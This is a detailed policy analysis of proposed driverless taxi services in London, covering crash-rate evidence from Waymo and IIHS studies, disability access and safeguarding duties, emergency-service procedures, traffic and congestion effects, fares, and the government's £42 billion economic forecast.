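The best check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the report of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. For example, they excluded a crash in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, only 22% met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

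The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, but that figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

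Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars at a 40% lower rate, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero. The reduction in crashes also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.

The cyclist finding is less reassuring for London. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 19% above the human rate, but that is too few to support a conclusion. The 95% range runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's larger record, with nine injury crashes where it expected 65, is better evidence, but it still needs an independent check.

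IIHS's authors are independent of Waymo, though Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with its staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also said that American data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

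Jang instead examined what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which requires no mileage data and can therefore include every company. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also uncommon. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle in front. This result held, with more uncertainty, when Jang left Waymo out. It supports the finding that driverless cars seldom run into others, but it cannot show how often they crash.

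Both studies depend partly on accounts written by the companies. Jang compared those accounts with the coded fields in the same federal reports and found that many left out important facts. For instance, in 18% of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the account didn't mention it. Teoh and colleagues avoided that problem by counting every crash in which the coded data recorded an airbag deployment.

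Insurance claims provide another check, since people have a financial reason to make them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come merely from driving modern cars. However, Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

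NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, says other insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Repair costs matter because a minor knock can break an expensive sensor, so a fleet with fewer crashes will not necessarily be cheaper to insure.

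### Why deaths are still too rare to judge

Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries and does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, and at that rate they would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

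At that rate, people driving 271 million miles would have about six. Only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower. Serious injuries are a reasonable early guide because fewer violent crashes should mean fewer deaths. However, software could have a rare fault that causes unusually severe crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised the same concern about the rarity of catastrophic crashes.

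Waymo sometimes claims more in its publicity than this evidence supports. In September, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between Waymo's injury crashes and its estimate for human drivers, not a count of identifiable people, and it would change if the estimate changed.

### Failures that the averages hide

A crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove round such a bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to correct the software. The school district in Austin had continued to report cases after an earlier software update.

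Britain has no equivalent rule about school buses, but the episode is relevant to London because a fleet with an excellent crash record repeatedly broke a basic American traffic rule. Waymo's recall over closed construction areas and its withdrawal from American motorways, both in 2026, also point to weaknesses that did not show up in its overall crash rate.

Robotaxis can also cause harm by stopping. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis, including Cruise's, interfering with its work. A car that delays a fire engine may make an injury worse, but without a collision, no crash database would include the delay. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard similar evidence of "disjointed interactions" with emergency services.

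Many robotaxis in a fleet can fail at once because they run the same software, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone must stop, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. In Wuhan, at the end of March 2026, a system failure stopped at least 100 of Baidu's cars in traffic, according to the police. Waymo has also suspended its Atlanta service because of flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

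Regulators therefore need to know how often cars get stuck, for how long and how many at once, as well as how often they crash. A single serious failure can also end a company's service, whatever its average record. Uber's driverless programme eventually closed after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise's eventually closed after its 2023 crash.

### What Baidu and Wayve have published

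Baidu has probably driven enough driverless miles for a comparison like Waymo's, but it has not published one. It has said that its cars average one airbag deployment in about 10 million kilometres, or roughly 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, and 0.05 in which one deploys in the Waymo car. Baidu's figure could be better or worse than Waymo's, depending on which airbags it includes. The figure also does not show whether Baidu's cars are safer than local drivers without a human benchmark from the same Chinese streets.

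Wayve has no public record of driverless passenger service, only miles with safety drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate, and both warnings apply to Wayve and Baidu in London.

### What could a year in London show?

Suppose a driverless fleet averages r injury crashes per million miles. If crashes happen independently, the chance of driving n million miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A record of n million miles without an injury crash therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n per million miles.

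The Irish Times reported a fleet of 15 cars for Uber and Wayve. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 547,500 miles in a year. A year without crashes would rule out only crash rates above about 5.5 per million miles.

Human drivers in London have a much lower injury crash rate than that. Transport for London (TfL) reports that police have recorded rather more than 20,000 injury crashes a year there in recent years, and the Department for Transport estimates traffic at about 20 billion vehicle miles a year. That is roughly one crash per million vehicle miles. Assuming an average of 1.5 motor vehicles per crash, a single vehicle is involved in about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet could have more than three times this rate and still have a reasonable chance of a year without an injury crash.

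London has about 100 road deaths a year, or one for every 200 million vehicle miles. Counting each death as a separate crash and adjusting for the number of vehicles per crash in the same way gives about 0.0075 fatal crash involvements per million miles.

| Claim | Miles needed without such a crash | Time for 15 cars | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury-crash rate no higher than London's drivers | 2 million | 3.7 years | 20 days |
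| Fatal-crash rate no higher than London's drivers | 400 million | 730 years | 11 years |

These are the shortest possible times, because one crash would lengthen them. Even a fleet with half the human rate would average 1.5 injury crashes over two million miles, so a more realistic test would allow a few. Suppose the test allowed 12 injury crashes in 13.3 million miles, which 1,000 cars would drive in about four months. A fleet no safer than London's drivers would average 20 injury crashes over that distance and pass only 4% of the time. A fleet with half the human rate would average ten and pass 79% of the time.

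A small fleet's first year reveals little about its safety, so a poor first-year result in London could be misleading, as it was in Austin. Teoh and colleagues studied 555,000 driverless miles there, almost exactly the distance in the example of 15 cars, and found two crashes that a person might have reported. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 3% above the human rate, but with so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

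Officials could assess safety sooner by tracking events that are more common than injury crashes, such as hard braking, near misses and requests for remote help. They would first have to show that these events predict injuries. Hard braking can prevent a collision with a child, for example, so fewer hard stops would not always mean safer driving.

### What carries over to London?

Waymo's reaction times and sensors should carry over best to London, along with the fact that its software does not get drunk or tired. Its American cars have also driven a lot at low speeds. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Lower speeds also make mistakes less harmful, because a car at 20 mph has less than half the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

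The benefit at junctions is harder to predict. Waymo's cars may manage to learn to drive on the left, but London has roundabouts and slow traffic, so it may have fewer of the high-speed crossroads collisions that they avoid so well in America. They could then prevent a smaller share of crashes than they do there, even if they drove just as skilfully.

The studies also provide little evidence about how safe robotaxis would be in London's rain. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and the share for human drivers was also small because the cities studied are mostly dry.

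Waymo could reduce injury crashes as much in London as in America, even with more pedestrians and cyclists. In London, people walking, cycling or riding motorcycles make up about 80% of those killed or seriously injured, according to TfL. In a hypothetical mix where 25% of injury crashes involved pedestrians, 20% cyclists, 20% motorcyclists and 35% only larger vehicles, Waymo would have about 85% fewer injury crashes if its American reduction for each group held. That is slightly better than its American average. But those reductions may not hold where people cross between buses and cyclists filter through queues, and the IIHS study had only a handful of such crashes.

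The human drivers used for comparison would also be different. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, compared with about 12 in the United States. On the American streets in the IIHS study, drivers are involved in fatal crashes at about three times the estimated London rate. A fleet that halved the American rate would still be in more fatal crashes per mile than London's drivers. The benchmarks for injury crashes look similar, at about 1.5 per million miles, but British and American police define and record injuries differently.

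The London Assembly committee, which noted public demand for stronger reassurance about driverless vehicles, is right to be cautious about American safety claims, but the American record should still carry some weight. Insurers face the same problem when they price cover in a new city. A common solution, called credibility weighting, combines the old record with the new one and gives the new one more weight as the miles accumulate. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on claims and safety research before its European launches.

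Suppose Waymo's American record gives an estimate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the company then has four in its first two million driverless miles in London, a rate of 2.0. If the London record gets a weight of 20%, the combined estimate is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 2.0) = 0.96, which is lower than the rate for London's drivers. With a weight of 70%, it is 1.61, which is slightly higher. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same four crashes, depending on how similar they think London is to the cities where Waymo already drives.

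## Will disabled passengers be served, and who helps when something goes wrong on board?

Every London black cab must be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair, and its driver must help that person get in and out. The London Assembly Transport Committee pointed out in October that none of the robotaxis on trial in London is wheelchair accessible. A driverless service could help blind people and guide dog owners, but people who must stay in their wheelchairs during the journey could not use these cars. A passenger who fell ill or felt threatened would depend on remote staff or the emergency services.

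### Which duties would still apply?

Most private hire cars cannot carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair. But under the Equality Act 2010, taxi and private hire drivers must accept disabled passengers and give reasonable help without charging extra. They must also carry guide dogs and other assistance dogs, unless they have a medical exemption. These duties apply to Uber and Wayve's safety drivers, who are licensed private hire drivers.

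A driverless service would have nobody on board to perform these duties. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, its cars would not count as taxis or private hire vehicles "for any purpose". The Equality Act's specific rules on wheelchairs and assistance dogs depend on those categories, so they, like the licensing rules, would apparently not apply.

The Equality Act also has general rules against disability discrimination, which require service providers to make reasonable adjustments. For road journeys, these rules cover listed vehicle types, including taxis, private hire cars and buses. A robotaxi with a permit does not clearly fit any of them, so a passenger might not be able to sue a company that refused her guide dog. Public bodies, including Transport for London (TfL) and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), have a separate duty to consider how their decisions affect disabled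 people. The DVSA could make the missing duties a condition of each permit.

### What the permit scheme requires

Before granting a permit, the DVSA must consider how far the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide such services for older and disabled passengers. This requirement concerns what people would learn from the service rather than whether it is accessible, so the DVSA could approve a fleet with no ramps if, for instance, the company planned to study how blind riders find their cars.

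Applicants must also explain how disabled people would book, how passengers with limited mobility would get in and out, including in an emergency, and how the service would accommodate assistance dogs. The Department for Transport expects companies to record and investigate every problem disabled passengers raise about these matters.

Each permit must require its holder to publish reports on the steps it takes to meet older and disabled passengers' needs. A report could list many steps but include little about their results. The Department for Transport says respondents to the government's consultation suggested including waiting times, the number of trips that used a ramp and how reliably automatic ramps worked. The government passed these ideas to the people drafting its guidance, but did not make the figures compulsory.

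An Accessibility Advisory Panel is helping with that guidance. Its ten members include transport researchers, an NHS mobility specialist and several people who have advised the government on disabled people's transport. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's self-driving unit, says the panel has no formal role in granting permits and its advice is not binding.

The panel aims to meet for about two hours every six to eight weeks. The Department for Transport's *Role Profile* (2025) offered members £150 per half-day and an 18-month term, which would allow for 10 to 13 meetings. The panel was due to start in spring 2026, so the first terms could end in autumn 2027, before any company has completed a year of driverless service in London.

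### What the companies offer

Waymo's Jaguars and Wayve's Fords are ordinary production cars with added sensors. A wheelchair user who can move to a car seat could travel in one if their folded wheelchair fits in the boot, but they might need someone to lift it in. For now, Uber and Wayve's safety drivers can do that.

Waymo has described many accessibility features, mostly for people who can get into a normal car. Blind riders can make the car play a melody or sound its horn, and the app works with screen readers and gives directions such as "300 feet to your right". Riders can also choose a longer trip to avoid crossing a street. For deaf riders, a display on the roof shows their initials, and they can contact support by text. Riders can bring guide dogs without advance notice, and the front seats move to make room for them.

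The horn may be a problem in London, because British law generally forbids sounding one in a stationary vehicle. Waymo has formed a network of ten British charities, including Guide Dogs, Scope and the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), to help test its service. Waymo's list of features does not include a ramp.

It is unclear what help Baidu's partners would offer, but Freenow's app could at least send a wheelchair user a black cab. Hina Bokhari, a London Assembly member, has pointed to claims that some operators abroad give wheelchair users free rides, TaxiPoint reported, but a free ride would not help someone who cannot get into the car.

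### What disabled people hope for and fear

Some blind people would prefer to travel without a driver. Robin Spinks, who is blind and heads inclusive design at the RNIB, called the technology "a new dawn in mobility" after riding in a Waymo in Atlanta. He hears every day about drivers who refuse passengers with guide dogs, and said that a Waymo would not cancel a trip because of the dog. Waymo published his account, and the RNIB belongs to Waymo's network. Waymo says that about 60% of British guide dog owners report refusals by ride-hailing services, but does not say over what period.

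More sceptical campaigners agree about the refusals. In *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people* (Giles, 2026), Rensa Gaunt of the disability rights organisation Inclusion London said that drivers who wrongly refuse guide dogs leave passengers stranded, and called an end to that risk "an exciting prospect". But she also said that many disabled people need drivers to help them find the taxi, carry luggage or use a ramp, and feared that this help would disappear, as it has on trains where operators have cut staff.

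Some potential operators are considering optional assistants who would ride along to help passengers. This could preserve both benefits, but the company would again have to pay someone, and the passenger might have to wait for an assistant.

Transport for All, a disability charity, and the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers told the London Assembly that disabled people would benefit only if companies designed for them from the start. According to a machine-written summary by Open Council Network, they asked for automatic ramps, accessible handholds and points for securing mobility aids. Even with a ramp, someone has to fasten the wheelchair so that it does not move when the car brakes. A black cab driver can do this, but a driverless car would need a device that worked automatically or that the passenger could operate alone. Removing the driver's seat would make room for a wheelchair,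 but British approval rules do not yet allow for such designs.

Disabled pedestrians also have reason to worry. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer whose work deals with disability, told Giles that driverless cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles, though he did not name a system or give figures. A car that made this mistake would still detect the wheelchair user but might predict their movement badly, because cyclists usually keep moving along the road, whereas wheelchair users may turn on the spot or wait at the kerb to cross. Companies could answer this concern by publishing how well their software recognises wheelchair users in London.

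Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, objects to companies using disabled people to defend their products. Williams calls this "the disability diversion", because it draws attention away from the need for accessible public transport. Better buses and stations would help more people than a small fleet of cars without ramps. But Williams accepts that some people would still need a taxi between home and the station, and has seen drivers turn people away just for having a wheelchair.

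### Harassment and illness with no driver present

A driverless car removes the risk of assault by a driver, but also a possible witness and protector. Many licensing authorities train drivers to spot signs of exploitation, such as a frightened child travelling with an adult or a teenager carrying drugs for a gang. Respondents to the consultation asked who would notice these signs in a driverless car. They also worried that strangers might get into a car someone else had booked, or attack it from outside. An attacker could trap the passengers by standing in front of the car, because it should not drive at a person.

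Harassment by strangers on board is mainly a risk in shared cars, and Uber and Wayve's robotaxis offer only private rides. But passengers may be afraid of someone they are travelling with, and unable to ask for help in front of that person.

The Department for Transport requires safeguards in the cabin, such as CCTV or other monitoring, and a way to contact remote support. It suggests a panic button but does not require one. Waymo says its riders can call support from the car at any hour.

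If a passenger has a stroke but can still press a button, staff can speak to her, call an ambulance and have the car stop somewhere the crew can reach. If she can't press it, someone has to notice that she is ill. If one employee watched ten cabins, a fleet of 100 cars would need ten people on duty whenever all the cars were in use. It would be cheaper to check only when a passenger failed to get out at the destination, but on a half-hour trip help could then come much too late.

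The committee did not hear convincing plans for passengers facing assault, coercion or a medical emergency. Companies may have better plans than they have disclosed, but passengers cannot compare those plans until the companies publish details such as how often staff look into the cabin and how quickly they answer calls.

The permit holder must report safeguarding incidents within 24 hours, the same deadline as for injuries. It must also keep records of safety incidents for at least three years and let victims see the data, as far as data protection law allows.

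### Cabin cameras and privacy

Staff who monitored the cabin constantly would more easily notice a passenger who had collapsed, but they could also watch people who were in no danger. A microphone would be more intrusive, since many passengers make phone calls or talk about private matters. A company could instead record the cabin and let staff view the pictures only after a call for help or a warning from the car. This would protect privacy better, but staff might miss someone who was under threat and could not call.

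The Information Commissioner's Office regards the use of personal data in automated vehicles as high-risk. A company might have to consult the Commissioner if a serious risk remained after it had taken precautions. Respondents wanted companies to publish how long they keep recordings.

### Who must pass a criminal record check?

The consultation asked whether safety drivers and passenger assistants should go through the same criminal record checks as taxi and private hire drivers. Of the 140 people who answered about safety drivers, 94% said yes, as did 88% of the 139 who answered about assistants. A smaller share, 76%, supported applying drivers' medical standards to assistants, partly because these might exclude disabled people who could do the job well.

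The government agreed about safety drivers, so pilot permits will require them to hold a taxi or private hire licence. Licensed drivers undergo an enhanced check, which can reveal old convictions, relevant police information and any ban on working with children or vulnerable adults. The law allows this check only for certain roles, and requiring the licence makes safety drivers eligible while the government considers changing the rules. The requirement also means that safety drivers are covered by a national register of drivers whose licences councils have refused, suspended or revoked.

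The government has not decided which checks passenger assistants will need. For remote staff, it thinks a basic check is reasonable at first if the company explains how it will protect passengers. A basic check shows only unspent convictions. The government notes that companies would typically record and monitor these workers' contact with customers, and that basic checks are also the norm for staff who take private hire bookings. But some remote staff might look into the cabin or talk to a child travelling alone, which a booking clerk cannot do. Once there is no safety driver in the car, these checks will matter more than those on safety drivers.

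### How emergency crews would handle a driverless car

Emergency crews first have to recognise a driverless car. The Department for Transport does not require outside markings, but expects most cars to have visible sensors. Police can also check a national database to see whether a vehicle is officially listed as self-driving.

The car must respond to sirens, blue lights and hand signals from people authorised to direct traffic. If it stops in an emergency crew's way, the crew can call the company's emergency contact. The department recommends that companies have someone available whenever the cars are operating or parked in a public place, and that they give crews instructions in advance.

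| What the crew has to do | What the company should explain |
|---|---|
| Keep the car still | How to disable it, or how to get the company to stop it remotely |
| Move it out of the way | How to switch to manual control |
| Free a trapped passenger | How to get into the car and what to watch out for |
| Make the electrical system safe | How the system differs from that of the original car |
| Recover a damaged car | How to tow and store it |
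| Investigate what happened | How to preserve and retrieve the car's data |

The company's incident management plan must cover most of these tasks. It must also explain how the company will detect an incident, respond to different scenarios, notify the authorities and get passengers safely to their destinations.

If a driverless car blocks a fire engine in a street with room for only one vehicle, a firefighter calls the company, which instructs the car to move or releases its controls. A firefighter who drives the car is liable for its movements until someone else takes over. Before handing control back to the software, the firefighter must follow the company's procedure and try to confirm that it has worked. A two-minute delay could matter a great deal at a fire, but the guidance sets no time limit for the company to answer the call.

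Seven emergency service bodies responded to the government's consultation. One representative cited cases abroad where robotaxis had blocked emergency routes, and warned that crews had no universal way to communicate with the cars or take control of them. London's crews might therefore have to learn different procedures for Wayve, Waymo and Baidu. The representative wanted the law to require companies to consult the emergency services, with formal risk assessments and written plans. The government instead strongly advises companies to do so, in addition to the DVSA's own consultation.

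Concerns about emergency services also came up at the London Assembly, including a call for clear protocols and robust remote support, according to Open Council Network's summary. Panigrahi, Waymo's product chief, told Saskia Koopman that the company had spent several months working with London's police and ambulance services.

Emergency services also asked the government what would happen if the mobile signal failed, which is more likely during a major incident because many people use their phones at once. Cars that stopped in the road when they lost contact could block ambulances, and the crews might be unable to phone the company.

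## What would robotaxis do to traffic, buses and fares?

Robotaxis would probably add to London's traffic unless passengers shared them or gave up their own cars. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Uber and Wayve's 15 cars are too few to affect traffic, so the effect depends on how large the fleets become and which trips they replace. It also depends on fares, because cheap robotaxis would compete with buses as well as other taxis.

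### How robotaxis add traffic

A robotaxi travels further than its passengers because it has to reach them and may drive around while waiting for a booking. If 45% of its miles are empty, a 3-mile trip takes 3 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 5.5 miles of driving. With an average of 1.4 passengers per trip, that is 5.5 ÷ (3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.3 vehicle miles per passenger mile. The figure for a private car carrying an average of 1.4 people is about 0.7.

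Total traffic also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. The example below uses an invented mix of 100 trips, each 3 miles long, and assumes that the buses and trains run whether or not these passengers use them.

| How people would have travelled | Trips | Vehicle miles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Private car | 30 | 90 |
| Taxi or private hire car, empty for 40% of its miles | 30 | 150 |
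| Bus, train, walking or cycling | 30 | 0 |
| Would not have travelled | 10 | 0 |

The robotaxis drive 545 miles and remove 240, so traffic grows by about 305 miles, or 3 miles a trip.

Even if all 100 trips replaced private car journeys, traffic would grow by 245 miles, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers. To avoid adding traffic, each robotaxi trip would have to replace about 1.8 car trips, so strangers would have to share rides. People could reduce traffic more by selling their cars. A household that used to drive 100 miles a week might travel 30 of them by robotaxi and walk or take the bus for the rest. The robotaxis would drive 55 miles for that household, including empty trips, 45 fewer than its car did.

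### Evidence from American cities

The best data on empty driving come from the reports that Waymo must send to California's regulator. Abdelhalim analysed 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025 in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. Passengers were on board for about 54% of the miles. That share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025, even though the service kept growing. A larger fleet shortened the drive to the next passenger but had no clear effect on the share of miles that cars drove while waiting for a booking.

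Human ride-hail drivers may cover almost as large a share of their miles without a passenger as robotaxis do. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% for Uber and Lyft drivers. If so, replacing them with robotaxis would change traffic only slightly, which would disappoint anyone who expected software to dispatch cars more efficiently. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog SF (2026) that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

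The estimate for human drivers comes from Denver, where the researcher Alejandro Henao drove for both companies and recorded 416 rides. About a third of the passengers he asked said they would otherwise have walked, cycled or used public transport, and another 12% said they would not have made the trip. This was one driver's sample in a city built around the car. Far more people use public transport in London, so robotaxis there could take a larger share of their passengers from it.

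*Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) estimated how Uber and Lyft affected delays in San Francisco. The study collected trip data from the two companies' apps and used a traffic model to simulate the city without their services. Weekday delays grew by 62% between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22% in the simulation. The model allowed for growth in population and jobs, but the result depends on how accurately it simulates traffic without Uber and Lyft.

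A New York study estimated that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day in the city if people took as many ordinary taxi trips as before, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported. The study also projected more traffic if the robotaxis slowly replaced Uber and Lyft cars, because it assumed a 14.8% higher rate of empty driving for robotaxis. Open Plans, one of the study's two sponsors, campaigns for less car use and publishes Streetsblog NYC.

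Empty robotaxis add less traffic if they can park. California's robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked, but the New York analysts thought cars would struggle to find spaces in New York, according to Streetsblog SF (2026). Parking spaces are also hard to find in central London.

### How much traffic would London get?

Based on the New York figures, each car drives about 147 miles a day. At that rate, 1,000 robotaxis would drive 147,000 miles a day in London, or about 0.3% of the city's traffic, and 10,000 would drive nearly 3%. These are upper estimates of the added traffic, because some robotaxi trips would replace trips in other cars. But the robotaxis would probably gather in the busiest areas, where each extra vehicle causes the most delay.

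The Mayor's targets for 2041 are 10 to 15% less traffic and 80% of trips made on foot, by cycle or by public transport. That share has recently been a little under two-thirds. A fleet of 1,000 cars would carry only about one in a thousand of London's daily trips, so it could hardly change the share. A fleet of tens of thousands could, and the effect would depend greatly on whether its passengers had switched from their own cars or from the bus.

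Buses also lose time when a robotaxi blocks the road. If one stops for three minutes in a narrow street, 40 passengers on a bus behind it lose two hours between them. According to Wolmar, Jeff Tumlin, the former head of San Francisco's transport agency, told the London Assembly that excessive caution had left driverless cars stuck in that city's roads and increased congestion. Wolmar cycled past a test car in London that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently because its software could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way.

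This evidence supports the Assembly committee's call for limits on fleets, but not any particular limit. Tumlin described real problems but gave no measure that London could apply to its own streets. GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* reported that Thomas Ableman, the former TfL director, was "not totally convinced" that a fleet of "zero occupancy vehicles" would make London's transport more efficient. According to CILT, he also thought robotaxis could help the Mayor's strategy if London regulated them properly.

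TfL wrote in 2025 that it still had to assess the effect on congestion. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, has since said that London will permit driverless cars only if they do not worsen congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital’s traffic* (2026). If he means this literally, any company will find it hard to satisfy him with a large fleet of unshared cars, given the American figures.

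### Which tools does London have?

TfL cannot cap the number of ordinary private hire cars. TaxiPoint reports that successive governments have said a cap would require an Act of Parliament, but taxi drivers noticed that TfL had limited Uber and Wayve to 15 cars. The limit seems to come from TfL's power over modifications to licensed vehicles, since EconoTimes reports that TfL said in September it had cleared the modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. TfL could therefore refuse to clear a sixteenth car with the same equipment, but it could not use this power to limit ordinary Ubers.

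The London Assembly committee asked for a limit on vehicle numbers before the robotaxis arrived, in *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry* (2025). A cap on robotaxis alone would do little for traffic if companies could add any number of cars with drivers. It would also limit the number of cars rather than the miles they drive. If the fleet were very small, each car might have to drive further to reach its next passenger, as Waymo's cars did in its early months in California, so the cap could reduce total traffic while making each trip less efficient.

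Central London's congestion charge has been £18 a day since January 2026, with a 25% discount for electric cars whose owners pay automatically. Black cabs are exempt. Private hire cars have to pay unless they are wheelchair accessible and carrying out a booking. A driverless car with a permit is legally neither a black cab nor a private hire car, so its operator would apparently have to pay even if the car were wheelchair accessible. The discounted charge for an electric robotaxi would be £13.50 a day, or about 68p a trip if it made 20 trips. Once the company has paid, it can drive the car in the zone all day, empty or full, at no extra charge.

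A charge per empty mile would target the problem more directly. Waymo's cars in California averaged 2.8 empty miles per trip at the end of 2025, so a charge of 20p per empty mile would cost the company an extra 56p a trip at that rate. TfL has had the power to create road charging schemes since 1999 and could in principle design one for robotaxis, but it would need reliable data on when each car was empty. The government has also announced a national charge of 3p a mile for electric cars from April 2028. That would add only about 8p for the same empty miles, too little to change how a company runs its fleet.

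In 2019, TfL said it would not allow self-driving passenger cars to keep circulating without passengers, according to Local Transport Today's *TfL rules out empty pods on London roads* (2019). TfL's 2025 policy contains no such ban. A complete ban on empty driving would be impractical because every taxi has to drive empty to its next customer, but TfL could distinguish that journey from aimless cruising.

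Kerb rules could help if the cars had somewhere to wait. TfL controls stopping on London's main roads, and the boroughs control it on most other streets. They could provide waiting bays outside the centre and fine companies whose cars stop illegally. Banning waiting without providing bays would give the cars more reason to keep moving. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* says the American public is "picking up the tab" for robotaxi services. Operators pay no fuel tax on electric cars and no parking charges while the cars keep moving.

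### What will passengers pay?

Uber offers robotaxi rides at its ordinary prices, so Eastern Eye asked in *Uber Robotaxis Cost the Same as Normal London Rides* (2026) what passengers gain by choosing one. For now, they mainly gain the experience. There is still a driver to pay, so the current price doesn't show what a driverless service would cost.

Waymo has said that its London prices will be competitive but sometimes premium. In San Francisco, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo trip in late 2025 cost nearly $20, compared with about $17 for Uber and $15 for Lyft, although the gap had narrowed since the spring. Waymo's passengers were apparently willing to pay more to have a car to themselves. In Wuhan, Baidu subsidised its fares, which started at 4 yuan (about 45p) in 2024. Both companies set prices to suit their strategies, so neither city's fares show what a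 robotaxi ride costs to provide.

Removing the driver should eventually lower that cost, but fares also have to cover sensors, cleaning, remote staff and the miles driven empty. At Waymo's California average, a robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles for every mile the company can charge for.

Lower fares would help passengers but probably worsen traffic. Robotaxis that cost more than an Uber will mostly attract people who already take taxis, while robotaxis that cost little more than a bus fare will attract bus passengers. London could have cheap rides without much more traffic only if people shared them, and Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers a trip in California is little evidence that they will.

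### Where do £42 billion and 38,000 jobs come from?

The government's economic figures come from *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a forecast prepared in 2020 by Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, rather than from a study of robotaxis. It forecasts that the British market for self-driving vehicles and their technologies will be worth £41.7 billion in the single year 2035.

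The forecast covers private cars as well as taxis, and assumes that 40% of new cars sold in Britain in 2035 could have self-driving capabilities, according to CILT(UK)'s *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution*. Most of the £41.7 billion therefore appears to be the price of whole cars, many of which people would have bought anyway. Worldwide, the central estimate for 2035 is £650 billion for the vehicles, but less than £100 billion for the self-driving technologies.

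When ministers announced the early pilots in June 2025, they said the industry could "add £42 billion to the UK economy". That is misleading, because the £42 billion is a forecast of the market's value, which is what customers spend, including on imports. The addition to the economy is what British firms produce, minus the materials and services they buy. An earlier edition of the forecast put the British market at £28 billion, but the value added by making the vehicles in Britain at £6.9 billion, according to Cambridge Econometrics' *Transport ‘revolution’ worth £28bn to the UK by 2035*.

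Connected Places Catapult's estimates for the world market in 2035 also range widely, from a low of £233 billion to a high of £1,764 billion. Between the two editions, the world forecast fell from £907 billion to £650 billion, while the British forecast rose by about half.

According to the Department for Transport, the study's 38,000 jobs are in producing the vehicles and their technologies. Wolmar finds the number "counter-intuitive" because he is sure thousands of drivers would lose their jobs. The forecast leaves out those losses because it was not meant to cover taxi driving. London's robotaxis will create few of the manufacturing jobs, since Ford builds the Mach-E in Mexico, Jaguar had the I-Pace built in Austria and Baidu's RT6 comes from China. Wayve's software jobs are a better example of what Britain could gain.

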